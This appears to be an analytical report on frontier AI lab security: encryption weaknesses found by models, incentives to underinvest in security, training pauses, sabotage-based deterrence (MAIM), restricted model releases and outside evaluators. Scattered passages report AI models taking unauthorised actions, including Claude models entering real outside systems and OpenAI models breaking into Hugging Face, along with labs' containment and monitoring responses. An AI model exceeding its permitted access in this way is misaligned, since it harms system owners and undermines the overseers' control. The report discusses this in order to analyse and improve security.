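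Labs also depend on software that they can't repair themselves. Anthropic's public tally of possible flaws that its models have found in other people's open-source software listed 37,966 on 2 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 percent. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software, but they had patched only 629, or about 12 percent. Anyone with a comparable model could find many of the unpatched flaws.

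Anthropic has begun to argue for a different approach, removing or closing off code that nobody needs to reach. This reduces the danger from undiscovered flaws as well as known ones. The company applied the idea to 25 open-source projects. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that after Anthropic contacted the developers of OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote computers, they put about a fifth of its code out of reach of anyone who hadn't logged in. A lab could apply the same principle to its office software by connecting fewer outside products to its Slack.

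### The encryption warning

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that threaten some of today's encryption. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Two strangers can agree on a key over the internet using methods based on mathematical problems that are easy to create but, as far as anyone knew, would take far too long to solve. An eavesdropper who had a shortcut for solving one of these problems could work out the key.

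The agency called the threat significant and told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to immediately speed up their move to newer methods. In a separate statement with two other government bodies, it said the advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". In Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, Filippo Valsorda, who develops cryptographic software, said such a statement was "not business as usual", while Joseph Hall of the company Quantum Secure Encryption said the government was not claiming that encryption was broken.

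OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December that the discoveries were theirs. They said they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some widely used encryption while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed. They don't affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods that the US standards institute NIST chose because they should withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. The weaknesses are also unrelated to a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption that Anthropic had published that week.

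The two companies didn't say which methods are weak, how much faster an attacker could now break them or when they made the discoveries. The secrecy is sensible, but it means outsiders can't judge how serious the problem is. The companies' plans give some indication, since they have moved up the replacement of their vulnerable encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* reports that Cloudflare, which handles a large share of internet traffic, moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027 and said it was acting on new information.

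Replacing the encryption won't protect messages that a spy has already copied. Intelligence agencies collect encrypted data that they can't yet read and store it until they can, a practice called "harvest now, decrypt later". If a government takes m years to replace its encryption and its messages must stay secret for s years, the old method must remain unbroken for m + s years from now to protect the last message sent under it. The United States and Britain aim to upgrade by the start of 2031, about four years away. A diplomatic cable sent just before then that must stay secret for 25 years would need the old encryption to remain unbroken until about 2056.

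Labs are less exposed than governments to spies who record encrypted data now and decrypt it later, because most lab secrets go out of date quickly. Few people would want a model whose weights were intercepted today and decrypted in 2030. Employees' personal records stay useful for longer, and could help a spy recruit or blackmail someone years later.

The method for breaking the encryption is a more urgent target for thieves. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that outsiders have recently broken into AI companies, and that thieves might also take any code-breaking methods the labs discover. Such a method could be short enough for an employee to memorise, so a cap on outgoing data would not protect it. An intelligence service could immediately start using it on encrypted messages it has already stored. OpenAI and Anthropic say they have restricted access to the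 findings and tightened security around their most capable models, three days after the NSA's warning and one day after the *Financial Times* reported that both rated about level three on RAND's scale.

According to *The New York Times*, the NSA asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. The agency did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) interprets the companies' joint statement as a sign that they are continuing the research. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The case for a pause is that neither lab can yet reliably keep out a leading intelligence service, which could steal any method they discover.

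The choice depends largely on how soon someone else would find the weaknesses. If finding them takes only a model as good as the ones OpenAI and Anthropic were testing, and Chinese models remain about seven months behind, a Chinese lab could find them in 2027 without stealing anything. Most governments and companies aren't due to finish upgrading until years after that.

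## Does rivalry make labs more or less secure?

OpenAI and Anthropic are racing to build the best model, and the ratings that the *Financial Times* reported in December 2026 suggest that neither could keep out a leading intelligence service. Some people who have worked at the labs blame the race for the weak security. Amodei accepts that competition can make companies careless, but argues that it can also push them to behave better. Rivalry seems to make labs protect whatever a competitor could use against them, such as unpublished methods, but also to make them reluctant to pay for defences that mainly benefit outsiders.

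### Arms races, capability races and security dilemmas

Labs and the companies that copy their models are in an arms race, in which each side's effort provokes more effort from the other. Labs hid their models' reasoning, copiers found ways to extract it, and Anthropic then changed its systems to stop them. Hackers and defenders are also in an arms race, since both keep adopting better models to search for the same flaws.

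AI labs compete mainly on capability. Each wants to build the better model first, so one lab's progress pushes the others to hurry. Better security at one lab puts much less pressure on the others. If Anthropic better secures its weights, OpenAI loses no customers, though thieves may then find OpenAI the easier target.

A security dilemma arises when one side's defensive measures alarm the other, which responds in ways that leave both less safe. This describes states better than companies. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) warns that an overwhelming American lead in AI could make China think its chance to act is running out. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which suggested that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if they thought American companies were close to human-level AI.

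### Why a lab might spend too little

Rivalry may weaken security because strict security slows research, and a lead of a few months is valuable. A lab bears all the expense and delay of its own security, but a theft also hurts others, including the organisations that a thief attacks with the stolen model. The lab therefore has reason to spend less on security than would be best for everyone.

Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team who now runs the non-profit Palisade Research, guessed in a February 2024 talk that security good enough to stop the most capable states (SL5) would take about a third of an AI company's budget (Ladish 2024, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*). Ladish argued that a company spending that much would fall behind competitors that didn't, and called this a "tragedy of the commons". Ladish thought commercial incentives might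 get labs to SL3, and perhaps a few to SL4, but not to SL5.

An example with two equal labs shows how this can happen. Each lab either works fast or secures its systems first. A fast lab has an expected loss from theft, L, equal to the chance of a theft multiplied by the damage to that lab. A secure lab has no such loss. The numbers are invented, and each cell lists Lab A's result first.

| | Lab B works fast | Lab B secures first |
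|---|---|---|
| Lab A works fast | 50 − L, 50 − L | 70 − L, 25 |
| Lab A secures first | 25, 70 − L | 45, 45 |

If Lab B works fast, Lab A gets 25 by securing its systems and 50 − L by working fast too, where L is the loss from theft. If Lab B secures its systems, Lab A gets 45 by securing its own and 70 − L by working fast. In both cases Lab A gets 25 − L more from speed than from security, so it prefers speed whenever L is below 25. The same is true of Lab B.

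When L, the expected loss from theft, is above 5, both labs do better if both are secure, because each gets 45 instead of 50 − L. But when L is between 5 and 25, each lab's best choice is to work fast, so both end up worse off. For example, if a theft has a 30 percent chance of happening and a lab would lose 50 from it, L is 15, and each lab gets 35 instead of 45. Below 5, speed is the better choice for both labs, and above 25, each lab secures itself without any encouragement.

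The gap widens if a theft from one lab also hurts the other, for example by giving a Chinese competitor a better model to sell. Suppose thefts from Lab B reduce Lab A's payoff by another 10 on average, and vice versa. Lab A can't prevent thefts from Lab B, so it still prefers speed whenever L is below 25. But two fast labs now get 40 − L each, which is less than 45 even if L is zero. Neither lab's figures include harm to the public.

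Unlike the labs in the example, real labs choose how much security to have and can change their minds every month, so each can respond to what the others do. There are also more than two of them, which makes an agreement harder to keep. Thieves can also choose their targets. A state that found Anthropic too difficult could try OpenAI, so better security at one lab may raise L at the other.

The example also assumes that labs know L. Most intrusions by state-backed groups go unnoticed for years, so a lab that has never caught a thief may put the chance of theft at 5 percent when it is really 60 percent. If a theft would cause a loss of 50, the lab thinks L is 2.5 and works fast, but L is actually 30, and securing its systems would be in its own interest. Labs may therefore underinvest in security because they underestimate the danger, and better information about past thefts would help even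 if competition stayed just as fierce.

### How well the premises hold

OpenAI wrote in August that its stricter rules for research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't say how long the delays were. AI agents now do some of the security work, which should reduce the cost. In the example, if speed were worth 10 more than security instead of 25, each lab would secure itself as soon as L passed 10.

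Some evidence suggests that a small lead is worth a lot of money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz considers this slow by Anthropic's standards and attributes much of the slowdown to a period when its models were less useful in practice than its competitors', though customers also disliked how one model's data was kept. The previous quarter's revenue must have been about $11.6 billion, so every ten percentage points of lost growth cost about $1.2 billion. But a company that grows by 45 percent in a bad quarter can survive being behind for a while.

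A Chinese company that stole Claude would lack the chips to serve many of Anthropic's customers, so Anthropic's own loss would be small. But an intelligence service can do serious damage with a model that only a few people use, and the victims have no say in Anthropic's security budget. This strengthens the case that labs underinvest in security.

Leaders have more to protect, because a thief gains most from the best model. Suppose L is 30 for the leading lab and 10 for the other one. The leader now prefers to be secure, even against a fast competitor, because it gets 25 that way and only 20 by working fast. The follower works fast and gets 60, so the leader may lose its lead by protecting itself.

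A large enough lead gives a lab time for security, since a lab three months ahead can spend six weeks on it and stay in front. The same is true of countries. According to Bauschard, Amodei argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Theft of model weights would shrink that lead and leave less time for other safety work. A company that wants to be able to slow down therefore has an extra reason to prevent theft.

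### What OpenAI's staff say

The most direct evidence that competition has harmed security comes from OpenAI. Five people familiar with its practices told Reuters that employees had raised concerns with senior managers and the board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. According to The Indian Express's version of the story, some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

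Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" and that moving fast mattered more to them than being secure, even from America's most dangerous adversaries.

OpenAI disputes this picture. A spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said the company is one of the world's most targeted organisations and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. Widmann said its recent actions showed the programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". These statements don't show whether OpenAI prioritised speed or security when the two conflicted, and the company gave no figures for its spending.

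The staff's account deserves some weight because five people gave it and it fits what is known about the shared code repository, which made work easier and secrets harder to keep. It is weaker evidence about motives, because the employees were describing their impression of what managers cared about and DePue was writing about AI leaders in general. Labs also keep an open culture to attract staff, though this is partly due to rivalry too, since they compete for the same researchers.

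OpenAI has at least partly changed course. In August it moved engineers to security, soon after the Hugging Face and Hacktron break-ins. Those two embarrassments seem to have prompted more change in a month than years of internal complaints had.

### The training delays

Both companies have also slowed their own training in 2026, which a lab that cared only about speed wouldn't do. They gave different reasons.

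| Lab and period | What it held back | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models, and its largest planned run for longer | Better monitoring, alignment and containment of its own models |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, and some hacking tests | Real-time monitoring and stronger isolation after its models had entered outside systems |
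| Anthropic, November 2026 to January 2027 | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Security of the weights, and alignment |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's pause to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might be "Critical" on OpenAI's own scale of hacking ability. Fortune notes that OpenAI's policy had already committed it to pausing at that threshold, and that this was the first time it had paused any AI development over safety. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and its own safeguards.

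OpenAI did not list theft of the weights among its reasons, but some of its changes should make theft harder. It redesigned its research network so that one compromised program can't by itself reach the internet or other internal systems. A thief who broke into a research cluster would need the same route out as a misbehaving model. OpenAI also began monitoring for data theft by its models, and now expects staff to stop a suspicious activity if they can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes.

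The pause also fits the two-lab example better than it first seems. An accident like the Hugging Face break-in brings investigations, bad publicity and government attention to the lab that causes it, so OpenAI had a selfish reason to slow down even if its competitors kept going. It would lose much less from a theft that nobody discovered.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and said pacing should mean giving labs enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) was less confident, because market pressure would help determine how long such efforts last.

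Anthropic's first slowdown also followed accidents, the three cases in which Claude models entered real computer systems. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security criteria before resuming its earlier work. Axios noted that neither company had stopped developing new models.

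Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run is the only one of these slowdowns that the company attributed to the risk of theft. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the October prospectus gave only one reason for the delay, stronger safeguards against the theft of weights and intellectual property. Amodei added alignment as a second reason in a November essay. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that training pauses could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors.

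Anthropic's six-week training delay is about a fifth of the seven months by which Chinese models trail American ones, and nearly half of a three-month lead over an American competitor. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* cites an estimate by the non-profit evaluator METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data, that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of work is worth about twelve weeks of last year's, so the delay matters more than it would have a year ago. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

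Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people, including some of its senior technical leaders, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens earlier, according to Mathur. The new group is about 2 percent of the roughly 5,300 employees Anthropic had at the end of September. It is only part of the company's security effort, and some of its members will work on alignment, but 2 percent is far below the third of the budget that Ladish guessed SL5 would take.

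Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier. During the wait, researchers may not use the model to make future models more capable, but they may use it for security, alignment and safety once the company has cleared it for internal use.

### What critics make of the delay

Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic kept releasing products while it talked about slowing down. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on the subject, and two more models ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November. The delay affects a model that would have come out much later. A commenter under StanislavKrym's repost suspected that Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Another replied that if the company were secretly racing ahead, someone inside would probably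 expose it.

The shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, but Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay. The rise also fits either view of the company. The delay may cost the company little because it is mostly for show, or because customers and investors value a lab that protects its main asset.

Anthropic had other reasons to announce a delay. Amodei is asking Congress for rules that would slow all the leading labs, and can now point to Anthropic's own delay. Its staff also wanted a slower pace. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. When both labs paused training in the summer, Roon, a pseudonymous AI commentator, called it a possible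 success for the letter and suggested doing it "proactively" next time, as Amodei says Anthropic did with the November delay.

Anthropic appears to have given up something of value partly because it feared theft, though it is less clear how much it gave up. The delay doesn't show that the company will reach the security it wants by January, since Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough.

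### The "race to the top"

Amodei thinks competition can spread good practices as well as bad ones. Amodei defines the "race to the top" as showing by example that responsible practices are possible and using market-like forces to get other companies to adopt them, not as building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. The main force Amodei describes is recruitment. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

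Mowshowitz accepts that this happens, but objects that Anthropic is also running the capability race and so draws other companies into both races. If the "top" is still far from safe, as Mowshowitz thinks, that is a bad trade. Amodei concedes that although the strategy works best for the leading company, being ahead also speeds up the whole field. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic won't slow the frontier by itself and expects to lose to its competitors unless AI can take over much of its research.

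Embedded evaluators are the best recent example of one lab following another. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI then did something similar. Security practices are harder to spread this way because job candidates can read a lab's published research but can't see who has access to its weights, and strict rules on travel and devices are more likely to put candidates off than to attract them. Both labs moved many engineers to security in the summer of 2026, but both labs' models had just broken into other people's systems, so the labs may have been reacting to those incidents rather than to each other.

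Competition more clearly encourages security when the lab itself would suffer the loss. DeepMind delayed its papers, OpenAI limited discussion of its first reasoning model to a "tent" of approved staff, and Anthropic accepted lost revenue to stop distillation. The labs had a strong reason to take these measures because competitors could have used what was being protected. The same secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check a lab's safety. Mowshowitz says that labs have given embedded evaluators less than full access, partly to protect intellectual property.

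Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes that labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on how fast they advance, so that each could take its time without losing ground to the others. In the two-lab example, this would move both labs from 50 − L to 45. But each lab could then get 70 − L by secretly speeding up again, so the agreement would need inspection, and Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying it. Tech Trenches calls Amodei's own remark that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" the strongest argument against relying on voluntary measures.

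### Could a lab be too secure?

One influential argument implies that the most secure labs might make war more likely. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, predict that no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every intellectual task. According to *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford's critique of their strategy, the premise is that the first country to build superintelligence could use it to build still more powerful AI, improve its hacking and speed up its weapons research, until even nuclear-armed opponents could not resist that country.

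A state that feared this outcome would try to stop the project. It could begin by spying, then quietly degrade training runs or make chips fail more often. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* lists physical strikes on data centres and their energy supply among the possible later steps. If every government expected this response, none would gain by racing ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

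The threat works only if each state can see into the other's projects and damage them. Superintelligence Strategy therefore calls it unwise to harden the largest data centres against attack, and warns that even rumours of such an attempt could frighten a rival. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences for a similar reason in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, because a country that could shoot down incoming missiles could strike first without fearing retaliation. Hardening data centres would create a true security dilemma, because one side's defences would look like preparation for an attack.

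The same plan requires labs to keep their weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says security must be strong enough to stop non-state thieves but weak enough for countries to see each other's progress and sabotage it. That is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, close to where OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly are already. On this view they need only modest improvements, and reaching SL5 could be dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left to deter them, which would be "a dangerously unstable situation".

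There are strong reasons not to keep labs' security weak on purpose. A state with enough access to a lab to sabotage a training run can probably steal from it too, and a stolen model would give it the capability it wanted to keep from its rival. Threats of sabotage may also fail to deter rivals. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks whether governments would develop the means of sabotage in time, whether they could use them repeatedly, and whether leaders would dare to, since most past examples come from wartime. *Against racing to AGI* adds that better algorithms and distributed training may eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, leaving saboteurs without an obvious target. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered critics by repeating that capable states would probably threaten sabotage rather than accept permanent inferiority.

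A lab could stop most thieves from taking its weights and still leave rival governments ways to sabotage a training run. An egress limit stops a thief from copying a file, but it does not protect the power lines outside the data centre or the factory that makes the lab's chips. Security interferes more with rivals' spying than with sabotage, because compartments and restricted clusters hide a lab's progress as well as its secrets. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that AI systems might one day inspect a project and confirm that it keeps to agreed limits without revealing its code, though they call this idea speculative.

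## Who gets a model, and when

A lab can reduce its exposure to thieves and copiers by letting fewer people use its models. It can keep a trained model for its own staff, offer it to a few vetted users, sell access through its own servers, or publish the weights.

| Choice | Who can use the model | How a thief gets the weights | What a copier can collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The lab's staff | Breaks into the lab or recruits an insider | Nothing without a break-in |
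| Limited release | Vetted organisations | As above, or from any partner that hosts a copy | Answers, by getting in through a partner or supplier |
| Access through the lab's servers | Almost anyone with an account | As above, with more data centres to choose from | Answers in bulk, until the lab closes the accounts |
| Open weights | Anyone | Downloads them | Answers without limit, and the probabilities behind them |

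Keeping a model internal stops copiers but makes the weights more valuable to a thief. Stealing a model that is already on sale gains a thief little beyond privacy and freedom from the lab's safeguards, while stealing an internal one provides abilities that nobody else outside the lab has. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic had an internal model that appeared to be stronger than Mythos, its best hacking model, and didn't plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

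A lab can close a customer's account or tighten a filter overnight, but it can't take back open weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. Those people can also train the safeguards away.

### Four reasons to hold a model back

A lab may restrict a model to prevent misuse, to prevent theft or copying, to gain a commercial advantage, or because it lacks the computing power to serve everyone. Public statements often mix these reasons up. If the lab would have made the same decision even if nobody could steal its weights or copy its answers, fear of theft or copying wasn't the reason.

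*Release tension* (2026), an article from The Economist, argues that labs gain from restricting their models even when safety is the stated reason. Others can't distil a model, or train their own on its outputs, if they can't query it, and the lab can add customers at the pace its capacity grows. Restriction also pushes customers towards the lab's own products, because independent tools such as the coding assistant Cursor can't offer a model that their makers can't access. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* suggests that a lab could go further, keeping its best model to itself and using it to build better software than anyone else. But the lab would then lose much of the revenue it earns by selling access to developers, so it can have commercial reasons either to restrict a model or to sell access to it.

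### Mythos

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. On 7 April the company announced that it would not put the model on general sale. About 50 organisations could use it through a programme called Project Glasswing to find flaws in important software, under terms that limited them to cybersecurity.

In the *System Card* for Mythos (2026), Anthropic attributed its decision to restrict the model "largely" to hacking skills, because Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. It judged that the risk of catastrophe from new biological or chemical weapons would stay low even if it sold the model to everyone. It also said its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction, which meant the company could reverse the decision at any time.

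The choice of partners supports the misuse explanation. A lab that only lacked capacity could have sold the model to the highest bidders, but Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others rely on. In June it added about 150 more from over 15 countries and required each to meet its security standards first, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

A shortage of computing power probably mattered too. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reported sceptics' suspicion that Anthropic couldn't handle the demand, and the company's reply that its only motive was safety. But in a draft blog post about Mythos that it had accidentally published, Anthropic called the model "very expensive" to serve and said it would have to make it "much more efficient before any general release" (quoted by The Information). Anthropic wrote this before anyone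 had accused it of hiding a shortage, so the draft is better evidence than the later denial. Prices fit this account. In April Anthropic charged five times as much for Mythos as for Opus 4.6, its best public model at the time. The version it released to the public in June cost twice as much as its Opus models. If the Opus price hadn't changed, that is a 60 percent cut, which could mean that the model had become cheaper to run or that Anthropic accepted a smaller margin.

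The public version, Claude Fable 5, came out on 9 June. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic still reserves for vetted users. Fable 5 passes certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release. It said the difficulty was making them both strong and precise. It may have solved this by giving up some precision, since its head of product management told Axios that some legitimate work would also go to the weaker model. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares just over a week before the release. The company therefore also had a financial reason to hurry, though nothing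 shows that the filing determined the date.

Anthropic would almost certainly have withheld Mythos in April even if theft and copying had been impossible. The restriction did keep distillers away for two months, but Anthropic didn't give that as a reason, and Fable 5 has a separate defence against them. That defence is imperfect if American agencies are right that Moonshot trained on Fable 5's answers.

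According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei later said that holding the model back from February to June had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic would have lost part of that lead anyway if it couldn't have served the model to everyone in April.

### The uninvited users

Two weeks after Anthropic announced the limited release of Mythos, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had started using the model on the day of the announcement. Bloomberg cited documents and a person familiar with the matter. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) adds that the group used it regularly but not for hacking. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

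Fortune (2026) reports that one member of the group that got in worked for a contractor to Anthropic. The group guessed where the model was hosted from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from the AI training start-up Mercor. Routine details, such as how a company names its web addresses, can therefore help an intruder. Anthropic's later account of contractors who obtained a key to its models may describe the same episode.

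These users could ask questions but didn't have the weights. A distiller with the same access could have collected answers that no paying customer could get. The risk of a leak grows with each partner. Suppose each organisation independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking access in a given month. With 50 partners, the chance of at least one leak that month is about 40 percent (1 − 0.99^50), and with 200 it is about 87 percent. A limited release is better at preventing millions of queries than at keeping every outsider out, because the lab can notice unusually heavy use more easily among 200 customers than among millions.

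### OpenAI's and Google's hacking models

OpenAI followed Anthropic a week later, on 14 April, by offering a version of GPT-5.4 with stronger hacking abilities to vetted users only. It had released the ordinary GPT-5.4 the month before, so distillers could already query that model, and OpenAI evidently had enough computing power to serve it. Concern about misuse is therefore the best explanation for the restriction, though OpenAI may also have wanted to match Anthropic's publicity. It would probably have restricted the model even if copying were impossible. It later offered the hacking model more widely.

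In July, Google announced a limited release of its own cybersecurity model to a small group of testers, on the same day OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, according to Conger in The New York Times. The best evidence about the motives of Google's competitors has come from comparing their limited releases with later general ones, but Google's model was too new for that comparison.

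### Three delays in the autumn

Amodei's November essay described three separate delays at Anthropic. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) treated them partly as one, reporting that the company had postponed the release of its latest model by six weeks. Readers can tell the delays apart by combining the passages Johnson quotes with Lotz's account.

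Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the software that detects dangerous requests. This would have been necessary even if theft were impossible. It also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Theft wasn't the main concern here either, since the summer's accidents had shown what a model could do inside a company's network.

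Only the third delay, the six-week wait before pretraining the next model, was mainly meant to secure the weights and improve alignment. Without the risk of theft, it would probably have been shorter, but alignment work might still have justified some of it.

A computing shortage could also explain a pause in releases. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. Those releases make the pause look narrower than the announcement implied, and they count against a severe shortage.

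### Countries, owners and competitors

OpenAI began blocking access to its programming interface from China in July 2024, and Anthropic doesn't sell Claude there. In September 2025 Anthropic also began refusing any company that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in countries it doesn't serve, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group can't become a customer. Anthropic said that Chinese law could compel such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to improve competing models by distillation.

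Amodei estimated that Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled firms cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue, and he later listed the ban among decisions that had hurt the company commercially. If copying were impossible, Anthropic would have less reason for the ban, though the possibility of Chinese military or intelligence use would remain.

The ban mostly stops companies that are willing to obey it. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026 all got around it through false accounts and resellers. It still prevents a Chinese lab from openly signing a large contract, and it gives Anthropic clear grounds for closing accounts it discovers.

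American labs also cut off customers that their rivals own. According to the investor Tunguz, OpenAI ended Cursor's access on 12 November, after SpaceX, which also owns the AI lab xAI, bought Cursor. OpenAI cited earlier breaches of contract. A coding tool handles many of a model's answers, so OpenAI could reasonably worry that xAI would train on them. Even if copying were impossible, OpenAI would have a commercial reason to stop supplying a competitor's product.

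Anthropic went further with Fable 5 by making the model less useful to people building large language models without telling them when it did so. Users could see the restrictions on hacking and biology. According to the system card, as quoted by Willison, the hidden limits would avoid speeding up the companies most willing to break Anthropic's terms. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* compares the policy to Microsoft banning customers from using its tools to write competing software. After a backlash, Anthropic kept the limits but agreed to tell users when it applied them. Protection against copying explains little of this policy, since someone can get useful help with designing a training system without training on the model's answers. Anthropic's stated concern was that AI was speeding up AI development, but the limits also protect the company's commercial lead, and both motives would remain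 if copying were impossible.

### Identity checks

Since April 2025 OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued ID before using some of its most advanced models through its API. One ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said it wanted to stop a small minority of developers from breaking its rules. But developers also needed verification to see summaries of some models' reasoning, which are more useful for copying a model than for most kinds of misuse, so OpenAI probably also wanted to make it harder to train other models on its outputs.

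Identity checks make false accounts more expensive. The campaigns that Anthropic described in February used about 24,000 accounts to get roughly $480,000 worth of answers. If each verified identity cost $20 on the black market, buying one for every account would double the bill. A copier could send more requests through fewer accounts, but those accounts would be easier to notice.

Identity checks would not stop a large company, and resellers can verify themselves and then pass on other people's requests. The checks also reduce honest users' privacy, and a store of passport scans gives hackers another target. They are therefore most useful alongside software that detects linked accounts. Vetting an organisation in person, as Anthropic can do with 200 partners, works better but is impractical for millions of customers.

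### What outsiders may see

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check a lab's claims. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing, is commercially sensitive. It has chosen to show more to a few trusted evaluators, who then publish their conclusions.

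In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware, and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, they generally can't see customer data, legally privileged communications or the models' architecture, among other things. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will try to share details when there is a strong enough need. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require cuts only within a few categories fixed in advance. METR can publicly object to a cut without revealing what was removed.

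Other evaluators have fewer rights. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access, with METR alone at the top. SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, is at the bottom and needs permission to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. Apollo can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. It can't publish what they tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. It can, however, report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for removals simply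 because a finding is unfavourable.

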